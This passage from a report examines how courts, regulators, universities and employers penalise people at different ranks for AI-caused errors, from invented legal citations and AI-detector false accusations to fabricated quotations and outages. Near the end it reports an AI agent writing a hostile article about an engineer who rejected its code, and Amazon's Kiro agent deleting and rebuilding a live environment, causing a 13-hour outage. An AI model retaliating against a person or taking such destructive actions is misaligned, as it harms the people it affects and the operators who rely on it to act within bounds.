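In England, a lawyer who presented himself as junior fared much worse. *Solicitors Regulation Authority Ltd v Abhishek Kumar* (2026) was the Solicitors Disciplinary Tribunal's first case about a lawyer's use of AI in legal proceedings. Kumar was a registered foreign lawyer, a status for lawyers who qualified abroad. The SRA was already prosecuting him over a criminal conviction for employing someone with no right to work. He represented himself and used AI to write his defence, which gave wrong references for some cases and misdescribed others. When the SRA pointed this out, he used AI again to write his reply,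 which contained more errors.

Kumar described himself as an unqualified lawyer who was used to being supervised. The tribunal rejected this argument because he was a regulated person who had to meet his profession's standards. It did not treat slips in case references as misconduct, but it gave "very substantial weight" to the fact that he repeated his errors after a warning. The tribunal struck him off the register, ending his right to practise as a registered foreign lawyer, and said it would have done so for the AI errors alone.

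That seems severe next to Lee's suspension. The SRA had not accused Kumar of dishonesty, he admitted using AI when asked, and the four cases listed by the tribunal all existed. Lee cited three invented cases and lied about them to a judge and her regulator. The comparison is loose because the tribunals sit in different countries, and Lee and the Law Society had jointly proposed her penalty. Kumar's conviction may also have influenced how the tribunal saw his use of AI.

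Other misconduct makes some suspensions even harder to interpret. On 24 November 2026 Ohio's supreme court indefinitely suspended Arleesha Wilson, a Cleveland lawyer who had cited four invented cases. When a judge asked for copies, she sent 1,395 pages of case law that did not include them. But Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) reports that she had also neglected clients and owed more than $647,000 in court judgments. The case does not show what penalty the invented citations alone would have brought.

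### A demotion in Victoria

The Victorian Legal Services Board, which regulates lawyers in the Australian state of Victoria, chose a penalty that depends directly on rank. A lawyer known by the court pseudonym "Mr Dayal" had given a family court an AI-generated list and summary of cases with inaccurate citations, and the judge referred him to the Board. According to its *Statement on the ‘Mr Dayal’ matter* (2025), the Board changed the terms of his practising certificate in August 2025. He can no longer practise as a principal, run his own firm or handle money held in trust for clients. For two years he must work under supervision, and both he and his supervisor must report to the Board every quarter.

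This in effect demotes Dayal, who was responsible for other people's work and must now practise under supervision. Principals bear ultimate responsibility for a law practice and must supervise its staff, as the Victorian Legal Services Board's *Commissioner Update* (2025) explains. Lawyers normally complete a period of supervised practice before they can become principals.

He was allowed to stay in the profession, as the Law Gazette emphasised, but he has to find an employer willing to supervise him. Losing his business could also cost him far more than most of the court fines described earlier.

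The order suits the error better than a fine does, because it gives somebody else a reason to check the lawyer's work. It will help only if the supervisor reads what he writes. Webb, for example, failed to read what Cervantes wrote. The Board could not have demoted a junior in the same way, since an employee has no firm to give up. For a lawyer already under supervision, the nearest equivalent would be to extend it.

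### Supervisors and firms

The case of Omid Zareh is a clear example of a regulator disciplining a supervisor. Zareh, who joined the New York bar in 1996, was one of the lawyers who reviewed a brief that an associate had drafted for a federal court in Texas. The judge found that AI had written the brief and did not believe the associate's denials. The judge accepted that Zareh had probably not known about the AI use, but found that he and his colleagues had acted in bad faith by denying it when they had not reviewed the cited cases. Zareh conceded that he had not supervised the associate adequately.

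New York's Appellate Division, First Department, publicly censured Zareh in *Matter of Zareh* (2026). Even this decision rests mainly on his own part in filing and defending the brief, and mentions the breach of his supervisory duty in a footnote. Zareh had been a lawyer for twenty years longer than Matos and received the same penalty. This is weak evidence of the court's view of seniority, because the court based both censures on reprimands that other bodies had already issued.

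The UK's Upper Tribunal has stated a stricter principle. It warned that a supervisor who fails to keep false citations out of a junior's work is likely to be more culpable than a lawyer who fails to check their own, and that poor supervision will probably lead to a referral to the SRA or another professional body (reproduced in Derecho Artificial). This explicitly applies the higher-duty test, though so far only as a warning about future cases. Georgia's supreme court, by contrast, punished the junior lawyer more heavily. It barred Deborah Leslie, the assistant prosecutor, for six months but only admonished the district attorney, according to Mealey's *District Attorney, Assistant Sanctioned For Fake Citations In Georgia Murder Case* (2026).

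The SRA can also investigate firms. Solicitor News' *Judge refers solicitors to SRA over AI-generated fake case citations* reports that a judge referred a solicitor, a director and their firm, AML Legal, to the SRA. A referral is only a request to investigate, and none of the disciplinary decisions described here penalised a firm.

The unlicensed brief writers in the Ninth Circuit case had no right to practise that the court could suspend, but a licensed junior can lose that right over an error that a supervisor also missed.

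| Lawyer | Experience and role | Main factors | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar | Registered in 2018; represented himself | Repeated the errors after a warning | Struck off |
| Lee | 30 years; worked alone | Lied repeatedly; clean record and remorse | Six-month suspension |
| Ardestani | 14 years; signed the motion | Not candid; clean record and family strain | 30-day suspension recommended |
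| Matos | Almost seven years; wrote the brief | Earlier reprimand; pleaded inexperience | Censure |
| Zareh | 28 years or so; reviewed an associate's brief | Earlier reprimand; defended an unchecked brief | Censure |
| "Mr Dayal" | Principal of his own practice | Gave the court an unchecked AI list | Lost the right to be a principal; two years' supervision |

### Medicine, accounting, audit and engineering

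All these decisions concern lawyers, and AI errors are unusually easy to detect in law. Opponents have a reason to look for them, checking whether a cited case exists takes minutes, and judges often name the lawyer in a public order. A false statement in an AI-written clinical note may go unnoticed in a confidential file until a patient is harmed. If the patient complains, the regulator may charge the doctor with poor record-keeping and never mention AI. An accounting or engineering firm may correct a mistake privately before any regulator hears of it.

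A lack of published AI cases in another profession would leave its junior members with little guidance on whether following a supervisor's instructions, or using a tool their employer had chosen, would count in their favour. It would not show that members make fewer errors or that the regulator is lenient. Existing duties, such as those in the Australian guidance for health practitioners, could still support a case.

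Audit would be a useful comparison with law because a partner usually signs the audit opinion, while junior staff do much of the testing behind it. If an AI tool invented evidence for one of those tests, the regulator would have to choose, as the judges did in *Hill* and *Cassata*, between holding responsible the person who produced the work and the person who approved it.

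## University cases: students and academic staff

A university usually has to determine whether a student used AI, because the student's offence is presenting AI-written work as their own, even though the text may contain no proof of who wrote it. By contrast, a judge who doubts that a case exists can look it up without finding out where it came from. Judge Jarbou fined Paul Kimmel without deciding whether he had used AI.

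### How a misconduct case runs

A case usually starts when a teacher suspects a piece of work or a detector (a program that estimates how much of a text AI wrote) gives it a high score. The teacher may speak to the student and then report them to a central office. An article that student Gabriel Lozano contributed to describes the procedure at the University of California San Diego. A student who denies the allegation goes through a formal review. If the reviewers find the student responsible, the penalty can be a warning, a lower grade or a suspension, depending on earlier violations and on the student's seniority, measured by the level of the degree.

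American universities commonly find a student responsible if they more likely than not broke the rule, a standard called preponderance of the evidence. A panel can therefore fail or expel a student even if it is only slightly more convinced than doubtful. The student can normally appeal within the university and then go to court. Students in England and Wales can also complain to an ombudsman, the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA).

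Universities rarely publish the outcomes of these cases. This spares students the public record that a sanctioned lawyer has, but it also makes it hard for accused students to find out how panels decided similar cases.

Wonkhe's *AI policies (and related misconduct policies) across the UK* (2026) draws on the misconduct procedures of all 140 UK universities. It describes universities relying more on students' declarations, admissions and vivas (oral questioning about their work), with fewer safeguards than student unions might expect. An admission spares the university from having to prove misconduct, but innocent students may also give in if fighting the allegation looks worse. A student named Lozano says Turnitin, a widely used plagiarism and AI checker, wrongly flagged his history assignment. His professor let him choose between redoing several assignments and facing an investigation.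 He redid them, so he has no formal finding against him and would not appear in any count of cases.

### Cases and penalties in numbers

The Guardian asked 155 UK universities for figures on AI cheating, and 131 responded. The responses showed nearly 7,000 confirmed cases in 2023-24, or 5.1 per 1,000 students, up from 1.6 the year before, according to NDTV's *Nearly 7,000 UK University Students Caught Cheating Using AI* (2025). Traditional plagiarism became less common, with 15.2 proven cases for every 1,000 students in 2023-24, down from 19 earlier, according to The Guardian's *Revealed*. Early figures pointed to about 8.5 the following year. Some students who would once have copied from a website may now be asking a chatbot, which is harder to prove.

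These numbers are already old, and they include only the cases universities caught. Surveys now find that more than 90% of students in England use AI to help with their assignments. Much of that use is allowed, so the difference between the two figures is not the number of undetected cheats. But the gap is wide enough that a student's chance of facing a panel probably depends a good deal on who marks the essay.

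The national figures do not break down the penalties. Complaints to the ombudsman are a poor substitute because, the OIA suggests, students may be less likely to complain after a light penalty.

The best-documented Australian figures come from Australian Catholic University (ACU). *University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat* (Bergin, 2025) reports that internal documents recorded nearly 6,000 referrals for misconduct in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI. Tania Broadley, the deputy vice-chancellor, called those figures "substantially overstated". She said that ACU had dismissed about a quarter of all referrals and that about half of its confirmed breaches involved AI.

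The two sets of figures are hard to reconcile. If 90% of 6,000 referrals concerned AI, only about 600 concerned anything else, and those 600 would have to account for half of all confirmed breaches. There could then be at most about 1,200 confirmed breaches. But about 4,500 referrals would remain after ACU dismissed a quarter. Either the documents overstate the AI cases, or many students whom staff referred over AI received a different finding or none.

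The United States seems to have no national count like the Guardian's, and each university keeps its own records. Known US penalties range from a short course to expulsion.

### Why detectors accuse so many innocent students

Madeleine, a final-year nursing student, waited six months for ACU to clear her. In the meantime her transcript read "results withheld", which she believes is partly why she missed out on a graduate job. ACU staff asked some students for handwritten notes and internet search histories, a practice that Broadley says has ended. One trainee paramedic handed over dozens of pages in response to a detector report that marked 84% of an essay as AI-written.

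Broadley told Bergin that ACU immediately dismissed any case that rested only on Turnitin's detector. Bergin's documents indicate that the university regularly relied on the detector's report alone. Both accounts could be true if some staff opened cases based on a score and others later dismissed them, but a student can lose a job before the dismissal. ACU stopped using the detector in March 2025, more than a year after learning of problems with it. The University of Western Australia's *New research shows students experience extreme anxiety when accused of academic misconduct* describes a survey at two Australian universities on the emotional effects of such investigations.

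Detectors miss some AI-written essays and flag some that students wrote themselves. The share of flagged students who are innocent depends on the detector's accuracy and on how many students cheated.

Suppose 1,000 students each submit an essay, and AI wrote 100 of them. This share is realistic, since Jha (2026), in *More than 50% of Australian university assignments used AI*, reports that 10% of the Australian work Turnitin checked between October 2025 and April 2026 was more than 80% AI-written, although this estimate presumably includes the software's mistakes. Suppose also that a detector catches 80% of the AI-written essays and wrongly flags 7% of the others. The 80% is assumed, but the 7% is roughly the rate that University of Maryland researchers found for one detector, according to ABA Journal's *AI detection tools might not be the answer just yet*.

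The detector will flag 80 of the 100 AI-written essays and 63 of the 900 honest ones. That makes 143 accused students, of whom 63, or 44%, did nothing wrong.

| AI-written essays per 1,000 | False-alarm rate | Guilty students flagged | Innocent students flagged | Innocent share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7% | 80 | 63 | 44% |
| 100 | 4% | 80 | 36 | 31% |
| 100 | 1% | 80 | 9 | 10% |
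| 500 | 7% | 400 | 35 | 8% |

In the first row, a flagged student is 56% likely to be guilty. A panel that only has to find guilt more likely than not could convict all 143 flagged students on the score alone, and it would be wrong about 63 of them. The University at Buffalo avoids this by requiring instructors to provide more evidence before a case can meet its standard of proof. Turnitin warns universities not to punish a student based only on its score. In 2023 the company acknowledged a false-alarm rate of 4% for individual sentences, which is not the same as the rate for whole essays.

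Many detectors rely on similar features, such as predictable words and sentences of similar structure, so an honest essay that sets off one is more likely to set off another. A second detector would flag only four or five of the 63 innocent students if its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first, but because of this overlap it would probably flag more.

False-alarm rates also differ widely between groups of students. Lozano cites a Stanford study in which detectors flagged more than half of the essays by people learning English. At a false-alarm rate of 50%, if 10 of 100 such students had used AI, the detector would flag 8 of them and 45 of the 90 who had not, so 85% of the flagged students would be innocent. The study tested older detectors, and newer ones may do better. Still, the British report *The perfect storm* names international students, those with English as a second language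 and neurodivergent students as disproportionately exposed to wrongful accusations. The OIA has told universities to consider the same risk. According to Library Learning Space, one of the six complaints it summarised came from an autistic student who had received a mark of zero and argued that the software was biased against their writing style.

In November 2026 Josh Fleming, director of strategy at England's university regulator, the Office for Students, said that AI detectors were not reliable enough for disciplinary use. The regulator wants more written exams, presentations and oral exams, according to *英格兰高校监管机构警告AI作弊，要求大学增加纸笔考试与口头答辩* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 that cites the Financial Times. The regulator has threatened to fine universities that fail to prevent AI misuse.

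Those fines would hold the university responsible for setting work that is easy to cheat on, which students don't control. Aformeziem (2026) argues in *Catching the wrong students* that AI detection in UK universities is unfair to international students. A reader, John Milliken, commented that universities were using detection to fix a problem at the disciplinary stage that they should have dealt with when they designed the assessment.

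### Stronger evidence in Harris and Yang

*Harris v. Adams* concerns a school in Hingham, Massachusetts, but people often cite it in arguments about universities. In 2023 two pupils wrote a script for a history documentary about the basketball player Kareem Abdul-Jabbar. Levenson (2024), in *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, describes how Turnitin flagged the script and the teacher, Susan Petrie, looked further. The document's editing history showed large blocks of pasted text. One of the boys had spent about 52 minutes in the document, while other students spent seven to nine hours on theirs. The first and third footnotes cited books that do not exist, the third by "Doe, Jane". According to the school, the boy admitted copying text from Grammarly, a writing tool with AI features.

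Petrie's evidence was much stronger than a detector score, because honest students rarely cite books that don't exist. The school punished the boys for gaining an unfair advantage, using technology without permission and passing off someone else's language as their own, not for the false references as such. The invented books served mainly as evidence of this misconduct, though in a court filing citing them would itself have been the offence.

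Both pupils received zero on two of the project's six parts and had to start again separately. The boy whose parents sued also got a Saturday detention and finished the year with a C-plus. The parents asked the court to raise his grade to a B and erase the detention. Magistrate Judge Paul Levenson refused to order this while the case was pending, and doubted that courts should second-guess school discipline short of suspension.

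Levenson's order gives schools less freedom than it may seem to. The school handbook did not mention AI, but it banned unauthorised technology, and the boy had attended a lesson that told pupils to cite any AI they used. A pupil who had not been taught this would have a stronger case. The ruling was also preliminary, and the family's lawyer said afterwards that the case would continue (Meyer, 2024, *Judge denies motion for preliminary injunction in AI case involving Hingham student*).

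Haishan Yang already had a doctorate in economics and was in the third year of another, in health economics, at the University of Minnesota. In August 2024 he took an exam that allowed course materials but banned AI. Brown (2026), in *U of M expulsion over alleged AI cheating upheld on appeal*, reports that the four academics who graded it suspected he had used AI. One of them put the questions to an AI program and found its answers similar to his. Yang denied the charge in a 35-page response. The university offered to settle informally if he accepted expulsion, so he chose a hearing.

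The hearing panel unanimously found that Yang had more likely than not used AI. It trusted the graders' ability to recognise AI writing rather than relying on detectors, and it pointed to irrelevant sources and missing citations in his work, as well as his repeated excuses and inconsistent testimony. Judges in the lawyers' cases also gave weight to evasive answers, but mostly when choosing a penalty for citations that were plainly false. The Minnesota panel used Yang's answers to help decide whether he had broken the rule, which is riskier because innocent people under pressure also contradict themselves.

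Human readers also raise false alarms. Aldan Creo, a graduate student who wrote part of the San Diego article, says staff accused him even though no detector had flagged his homework, and advised him to "write more like a human". The Minnesota graders, however, may have been right about Yang. TechSpot reports that a year earlier he had handed in homework containing what looks like an instruction to a chatbot to rewrite the text more casually and in the style of a foreign student. He said he had used AI only to check his English, and received a warning.

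The panel expelled him because it thought he had destroyed the trust doctoral students and their professors need. Minnesota Daily reports that he appears to be the first student the university has expelled over AI. He saw the punishment as a death penalty, according to MPR News' *‘A death penalty’* (2025).

Yang sued one of the professors for defamation in state court, seeking $760,000, and several university employees in federal court, seeking $575,000. He also filed a discrimination complaint with the state's human rights department and a claim about access to data. The federal judge dismissed his suit in October 2025. According to LCW, the judge found that Yang had received proper notice, an advocate and a full chance to present evidence. The judge also considered Yang's procedural claims premature because he had not yet used every remedy available in Minnesota, and therefore left him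 free to file again.

On 2 February 2026 the Minnesota Court of Appeals upheld the expulsion. The judges held that substantial evidence supported the panel's finding and that the university had followed its own procedures. They did not decide for themselves whether Yang had cheated. Some of his other cases were still open that month.

Expulsion is a heavier penalty than nearly all the lawyers in the previous sections received, including some who had lied to judges. The panel applied a form of the higher-duty test when it emphasized trust, because it expected more of a doctoral student than a university might expect of a beginner. But the exam explicitly banned AI, which would have made this a serious case at any level.

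### A finding that a judge overturned

Orion Newby was a first-year student at Adelphi University in New York, enrolled in a support programme for autistic students. In November 2024 he submitted a history essay that he had written with help from one of the programme's tutors. His professor, Micah Oelze, gave it zero after Turnitin's detector scored it as 100% AI-generated, and reported him. Newby denied using AI to write it and sent in results from two other detectors, which had found no AI writing.

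The university's academic integrity officer, Michael Lacombe, told Newby that he was responsible for a violation and had to attend a plagiarism workshop. Oelze then emailed Newby to say he was surprised. He had expected Lacombe's team to review the file and reach its own decision, but the system seemed to treat a student as responsible unless the student objected again. He encouraged Newby to object. Newby appealed, and Lacombe, who had made the original decision, rejected the appeal.

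In *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* (Marber, 2026), Judge Randy Sue Marber annulled the finding against Newby and ordered the university to clear his record. She held that Oelze's email undermined the accusation on which everything else depended. Adelphi had also denied Newby an adviser of his choice, ignored his detector results and sent his appeal to the same person. Marber did not need to decide who had written the essay, and she did not explain why two detector results in Newby's favor should outweigh one against him. Under Adelphi's rules, though, Lacombe should at least have considered the two results.

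Oelze and Lacombe had each left the real decision to the other, much as LoDuca left the reading to Schwartz in *Mata*. The professor thought the office would investigate, and the office adopted the professor's report. Newby, who had the lightest penalty of the students described here, won in court because his university had followed the worst procedure. Yang, who had the heaviest, lost after his university had given him a full hearing.

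### Who answers for a false accusation?

If Newby or Madeleine wrote their own work, the detector's score was an AI-caused error. The people who relied on that score were senior to the people it harmed and had more control, because they chose the software and decided how to use its results.

A lecturer who trusts a detector makes a very similar mistake to a student who trusts a chatbot's list of books. Both accept an answer that the tool's maker warns may be wrong. The boy in Hingham received two zeros and a detention. Marber ordered Adelphi to clear Newby's record but imposed no penalty on Oelze or Lacombe. ACU expressed regret, sped up its investigations and stopped using the detector.

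There are good reasons not to punish lecturers for reporting a suspicion in good faith. Punishment might discourage them from reporting, and many had little training. Leah Kaufmann, an ACU academic and union official, told Bergin that the university had left its teaching staff to deal with AI, with policies that were missing or changed every semester. The control test would place most of the responsibility on the university, because it bought the detector, knew of the detector's problems for more than a year, and could have forbidden staff to open a case on its score alone.

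### Academics who use AI in their own work

A student at Northeastern University in Boston formally complained after discovering that her professor had used ChatGPT to produce course notes without telling the class. She asked for a refund of her tuition fees, which the university did not grant. In *‘It’s just bots talking to bots’* (Nolan, 2025), academics described the use of AI to prepare classes and mark work as "pervasive".

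Professors have faced consequences for AI errors when they worked for courts. A judge excluded Jeff Hancock's evidence because it cited two non-existent articles, and the surgeon in Darmstadt lost his fee. In their ordinary work, academics are less likely to have an opponent with a reason to check every reference. Most of the fabricated references that Zhao and colleagues traced from biology preprints into journals survived editing and peer review, so the researchers who cited them probably heard nothing about them.

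Medical journals' rules make every author accountable for the paper, and an editor who rejects or retracts it over an invented reference does so for all of them. The junior and senior authors then receive the same sanction, as the two pupils in Hingham did, but it will rarely affect them equally. A professor with two hundred publications can withstand the loss of one, but a doctoral student may lose the only paper on their CV, even if the professor added the false reference.

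Under a ban on future submissions, a laboratory head who is named on every paper from the group would be unable to submit any of them, while a student might have nothing ready to submit that year. A journal that wanted to assign responsibility by control over the error rather than by rank would have to ask who added the reference and who had agreed to check it, but authors seldom keep a record of either.

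### The double-standard charge

Students complain that staff punish them for using a tool that staff use freely. In 2025 the University of California, Los Angeles offered its staff a discounted version of ChatGPT. Jordan Han, a first-year student, told the student newspaper, the Daily Bruin, that professors who forbid ChatGPT should not be able to use it either. The article, *UCLA’s AI policies must be consistent, include more regulations on faculty use*, also quotes Zrinka Stahuljak, a literature professor at the university, who said it had given staff no guidance on using ChatGPT.

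The best reason to let lecturers use AI for slides and notes while banning it from exams is that universities assess students on learning and staff on results. A first-year essay on world history is needed only as evidence of what the student has learned. Lecture notes are useful if they are accurate and clear, whether a person or AI drafted them.

It works less well for marking. A grade is supposed to be the judgement of someone who has read the work, and employers rely on it as such. One teaching assistant told Nolan they had 70 to 90 papers to grade while studying full-time and holding a job. The assistant gave ChatGPT the marking criteria and an example of a good paper, then reviewed and edited its output. When the assistant gave it an obviously AI-written paper, ChatGPT graded it very highly. A marker who relied on that grade would also have produced a bad result, by rewarding a student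 the university is trying to catch. Much of the fault would lie with whoever gave one person that many papers.

The reply also gives lecturers no reason to hide their use of AI. The Hingham school told pupils who used AI to attach the whole exchange and explain why they had needed it, while the Northeastern professor did not tell the class about using it. Openness need not be a burden. Ron Martinez, who teaches English at the Federal University of Paraná in Brazil, tells students how he uses AI, and has used it as a second marker to check his own grades. He raised several as a result, including that of a quiet student he realised he had undervalued.

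Anyone who makes this reply should also accept stricter responsibility for staff errors. If universities judge academics by results, then an academic who publishes a false reference or falsely accuses a student has failed at the job they are paid to do, and honest effort should excuse a lecturer less than it excuses a student. In practice, universities have formal procedures for suspected AI use by students, but Rob Anthony, who teaches at Hult International Business School, told Nolan that there was "very little oversight" of how academics grade.

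Doctoral students do the work of both students and academic staff. Their thesis tests what they have learned, but other researchers rely on the papers they publish from it. Many also teach and mark. The same person may therefore face expulsion for using AI in an exam, share the blame for a professor's false reference, and use ChatGPT to grade undergraduates without being questioned about it.

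## How employers and public bodies have responded

An employer can deal with an AI-caused error without holding a hearing or publishing a decision. It chooses who investigates, whom to discipline and how much to tell the public. Most of what outsiders know comes from journalists, parliamentary questions and the employers' own statements, which seldom explain each person's part in the error as fully as Judge Kang did in *Hill*.

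### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) hired the consulting firm Deloitte for about A$440,000 to review the system that automates penalties for welfare claimants. Soon after DEWR published the final report in 2025, Chris Rudge, a welfare academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited works by his colleagues that he knew did not exist, according to Accounting Times' *Partner responsible for Deloitte AI bungle reportedly leaving the firm* (2025). Two of these were books attributed to the same legal scholar. The report also contained a fabricated quotation from a federal court judgment, according to CFO Dive.

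DEWR had agreed that Deloitte could use AI to analyse computer code. Deloitte's staff also used it to summarise a court case and to complete and format citations. Letters in DEWR's *Documents released under FOI* show that Deloitte admitted this to the Department of Finance in September 2025 and claimed that DEWR already knew the cause of the errors. Tania Rishniw, a deputy secretary at DEWR, replied that Deloitte had apologised for the errors but never told DEWR that AI had caused them.

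Rishniw demanded that Deloitte repay the last instalment of its fee, A$97,587.11, because the report fell short of professional standards and Deloitte had broken its own policy on telling clients about AI. Deloitte repaid the instalment, about 22% of the contract's value, but stood by its findings. DEWR left the recommendations unchanged.

The public explanation was milder than the letters. The web page for DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review Final Report* (2025) mentions only "a small number of corrections to references and footnotes". In October, Deloitte's chief executive, Joanne Gorton, apologised to DEWR in writing that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed" (Deloitte, 2025). She did not say who should have followed them.

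DEWR removed the names of Deloitte's staff before releasing the letters. Media Dragon's *Deloitte partner exits over AI error-riddled report* (2025) includes a December article from the *Australian Financial Review* in which an anonymous source said the partner responsible was "retiring". DEWR's head, Natalie James, believed Deloitte had disciplined staff for failing to check AI output, but did not know how many. The most senior person involved therefore seems to have lost the most, though it is unclear whether the partner chose to leave or what happened to whoever formatted the citations.

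Barbara Pocock, a Greens senator, objected that removing "one bad apple" would not change the firm's culture. The Department of Finance seems to have shared some of her concern, as it asked every federal agency that had hired Deloitte in the past year about any wider worries with the firm's work. It also investigated whether Deloitte had broken the government's code for suppliers.

### A match that never took place

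In November 2025, supporters of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv were banned from attending their team's match against Aston Villa in Birmingham. The ban was based on a briefing from West Midlands Police, which had classed the match as high risk. Inspectors later found eight inaccuracies in the force's advice, according to Al-Monitor (2026), including a reference, generated by Microsoft's chatbot Copilot, to a match between Maccabi and West Ham that never took place.

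Craig Guildford, the chief constable of West Midlands Police, first told MPs that the error came from a Google search and denied that the force had used AI. In January 2026 he admitted that it had come from Copilot, and he retired within days. Paul's *West Midlands Police chief allowed to retire with full pension* reports that he kept his pension, and the Coventry Observer's *Ex-West Midlands Police Chief Handed £57,800 on Departure* (2026) reports that he also received £57,800 on leaving.

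Chief Constable Guildford's retirement is weak evidence of how police forces punish AI errors, because inspectors also found that the force had greatly exaggerated disorder around an earlier Maccabi match in Amsterdam, and Guildford had given MPs false information. He said he retired because a "political and media frenzy" was harming the force (Jacques, 2026, *West Midlands Police chief constable retires amid criticism*).

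In August 2026 the Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC, 2026) announced that it was investigating five people. It suspects three of them of gross misconduct, the more serious category, and each allegation fits the person's role. A staff member allegedly took false information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of the briefing. A senior officer who led the drafting allegedly failed to ensure that the briefing was accurate. Guildford may have failed to ensure that such an influential document received enough scrutiny.

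Two other senior officers face the lesser allegation of misconduct, one of them partly over how they oversaw the briefing. The IOPC said these notices might not lead to disciplinary proceedings, and it appears not to have announced any findings by December 2026.

The IOPC said in January that Guildford's retirement would not end its interest in his conduct. This matters for consistency because a chief constable could otherwise avoid an investigation by retiring, while the member of staff who ran the searches, who perhaps could not afford to leave, would have to face one. But even if the IOPC finds the same level of misconduct at both ranks, Guildford can no longer lose his job over it.

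### A KPMG partner's training test

KPMG Australia penalised a partner for misconduct with an AI tool, regardless of whether the tool made an error. The partner, a registered company auditor, was taking an internal course on using AI. Participants were allowed to download a reference manual, but the partner uploaded it to an AI tool to answer an exam question, and the firm's monitoring detected this. KPMG took about A$10,000 from the partner's future income, according to International Accounting Bulletin, and made the partner resit the test.

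The Irish Times' *KPMG partner in Australia fined over using AI to pass AI test* (2026) reports that KPMG caught more than two dozen staff using AI in internal exams that financial year. It does not report what penalties, if any, the others received, so the partner's fine does not show whether KPMG is stricter with partners. Australia's corporate regulator said it would wait for the accountants' professional body to begin disciplinary proceedings. Audit firms do not have to report this kind of misconduct, because individual partners are supposed to report themselves. Disclosure therefore depends largely on the partner's honesty.

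### Invented quotations in the news

News organisations offer a closer comparison between ranks, because reporters, freelancers and executives have all published false material from AI tools.

In February 2026, Benj Edwards, then the senior AI reporter at the technology site Ars Technica, co-wrote an article about Scott Shambaugh, an engineer who had rejected code from an AI agent. The agent had then generated a hostile article about Shambaugh. Edwards's article attributed to Shambaugh quotations that ChatGPT had made up. Edwards openly took responsibility and explained that he had been ill with flu when he wrote it, according to Techdirt's *Ars Fires Reporter For Accidentally Using Fake AI Quotes*.

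Ars Technica's *Editor's Note* (2026) said the episode broke the site's written policy and appeared to be an "isolated incident." TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes* reports that the site retracted the article and fired Edwards. His co-author, Kyle Orland, said he had always followed the policy to the best of his knowledge. Readers don't know who edited the article or whether that person checked the quotations.

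Peter Vandermeersch was much more senior. He had edited the Dutch newspaper NRC and run the Irish division of its publisher, Mediahuis, before becoming the company's fellow in "journalism and society". In March 2026 an NRC investigation found false quotations in 15 of the 53 pieces he had written in that role. Seven of the people he quoted confirmed they had never said the words, according to Euronews (2026). He admitted using AI to help write the pieces, and Mediahuis suspended him (DutchNews, *Former NRC editor suspended for using AI quotes which are fake*, 2026).

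Edwards lost his job over one article, while Vandermeersch's known penalty for 15 articles was a suspension. The difference may reflect leniency towards a senior figure, but the two men had different employers, and Mediahuis may have later imposed a harsher penalty without announcing it.

The New York Times has dealt with AI errors by both a freelancer and a bureau chief. In March 2026 it stopped working with Alex Preston, a freelance reviewer, after an AI tool inserted passages from a Guardian review into his draft and he failed to notice. TheWrap's *New York Times Cuts Ties With Book Review Writer Over AI Use* quotes the paper as calling this "a serious violation" of its standards. Two months later the Times corrected an article by its Canada bureau chief, which had presented an AI summary of a politician's views as a direct quotation. The paper wrote in the correction that the reporter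 should have checked the tool's output, according to the Columbia Journalism Review, and declined to comment further.

The Times then reminded its freelancers not to submit anything generative AI had produced or modified. Arab News' *NYT warns freelancers over AI use following string of accidents* (2026) describes that warning but no penalty for the bureau chief. Plagiarism and a false quotation are different errors, and a staff journalist, unlike a freelancer, can be warned privately. Still, the bureau chief was publicly criticized for not checking the tool's output, while the rule for freelancers forbids using the tool at all, so a freelancer can lose work for something a staff reporter may be allowed to do.

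Companies can also easily stop working with freelancers. In May 2025 the Chicago Sun-Times and the Philadelphia Inquirer printed a summer reading list that included books that do not exist. Marco Buscaglia, a freelancer, had used AI to produce it for King Features, a company that supplies material to newspapers. *AI in journalism* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that King Features ended its relationship with him. The Sun-Times admitted that its editors had not reviewed the list before printing it, and changed its policy on outside material. It announced no penalty for anyone who had allowed the list to be printed.

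Some editors have accepted blame in public. Kevin Edwards of the Mississippi Free Press wrote that "the mistake was mine" after publishing an AI-written column by an author who turned out to be fake. Wired admitted that it had published an article it believed AI had fabricated without a proper fact-check or an edit by a senior editor. The editors may have suffered little for these admissions, but they explained how supervision failed, which Deloitte did not do in its apology.

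An employer may also respond differently when it chose the tool. In 2023 the technology site CNET corrected 41 of 77 articles its editors had produced with the company's own AI system, and its editor-in-chief announced that the site had paused the system. By contrast, Edwards, Preston and Buscaglia had each chosen to use a tool, and their publishers removed them. The control test partly justifies this difference, since CNET's management had decided to run the experiment, but it does not explain why editors who approve false material so rarely face a public penalty.

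### Amazon's coding agents

A coding agent can change live software, so its mistakes may do damage before anyone checks its work. In December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, let its coding tool Kiro make changes to a service that customers use to track their costs. Kiro deleted and rebuilt the environment the service ran in, which interrupted the service for 13 hours, according to the Financial Times article *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*.

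Amazon blamed "user error", in this case "misconfigured access controls", and said the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. The outage affected one service in one of Amazon's 39 regions. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* reports that Amazon's AI tools had the same permissions as a human operator and that nobody had to review their changes.

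Narrower permissions would have limited the damage, as Amazon says. But permissions explain only why Kiro could delete the environment, and a better tool with the same permissions might not have deleted it. Amazon also makes Kiro, so it has a commercial reason to blame the settings, whereas an employer that buys its tools from another company could complain to the supplier.

In March 2026 Amazon's shopping site went down for nearly six hours, in one of several outages within a week. The Financial Times quoted an internal note that described a "trend of incidents" and listed changes made with generative AI among the factors. Amazon replied that only one of the recent incidents had involved AI tools, and that none had involved AI-written code. In that incident an engineer followed wrong advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon called the cause "unrelated to AI",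 arguing that its systems had let a user error spread too far. An error that results from following an AI tool's false advice is still AI-caused, even if better safeguards would have contained it.

### Should senior engineers approve juniors' changes?

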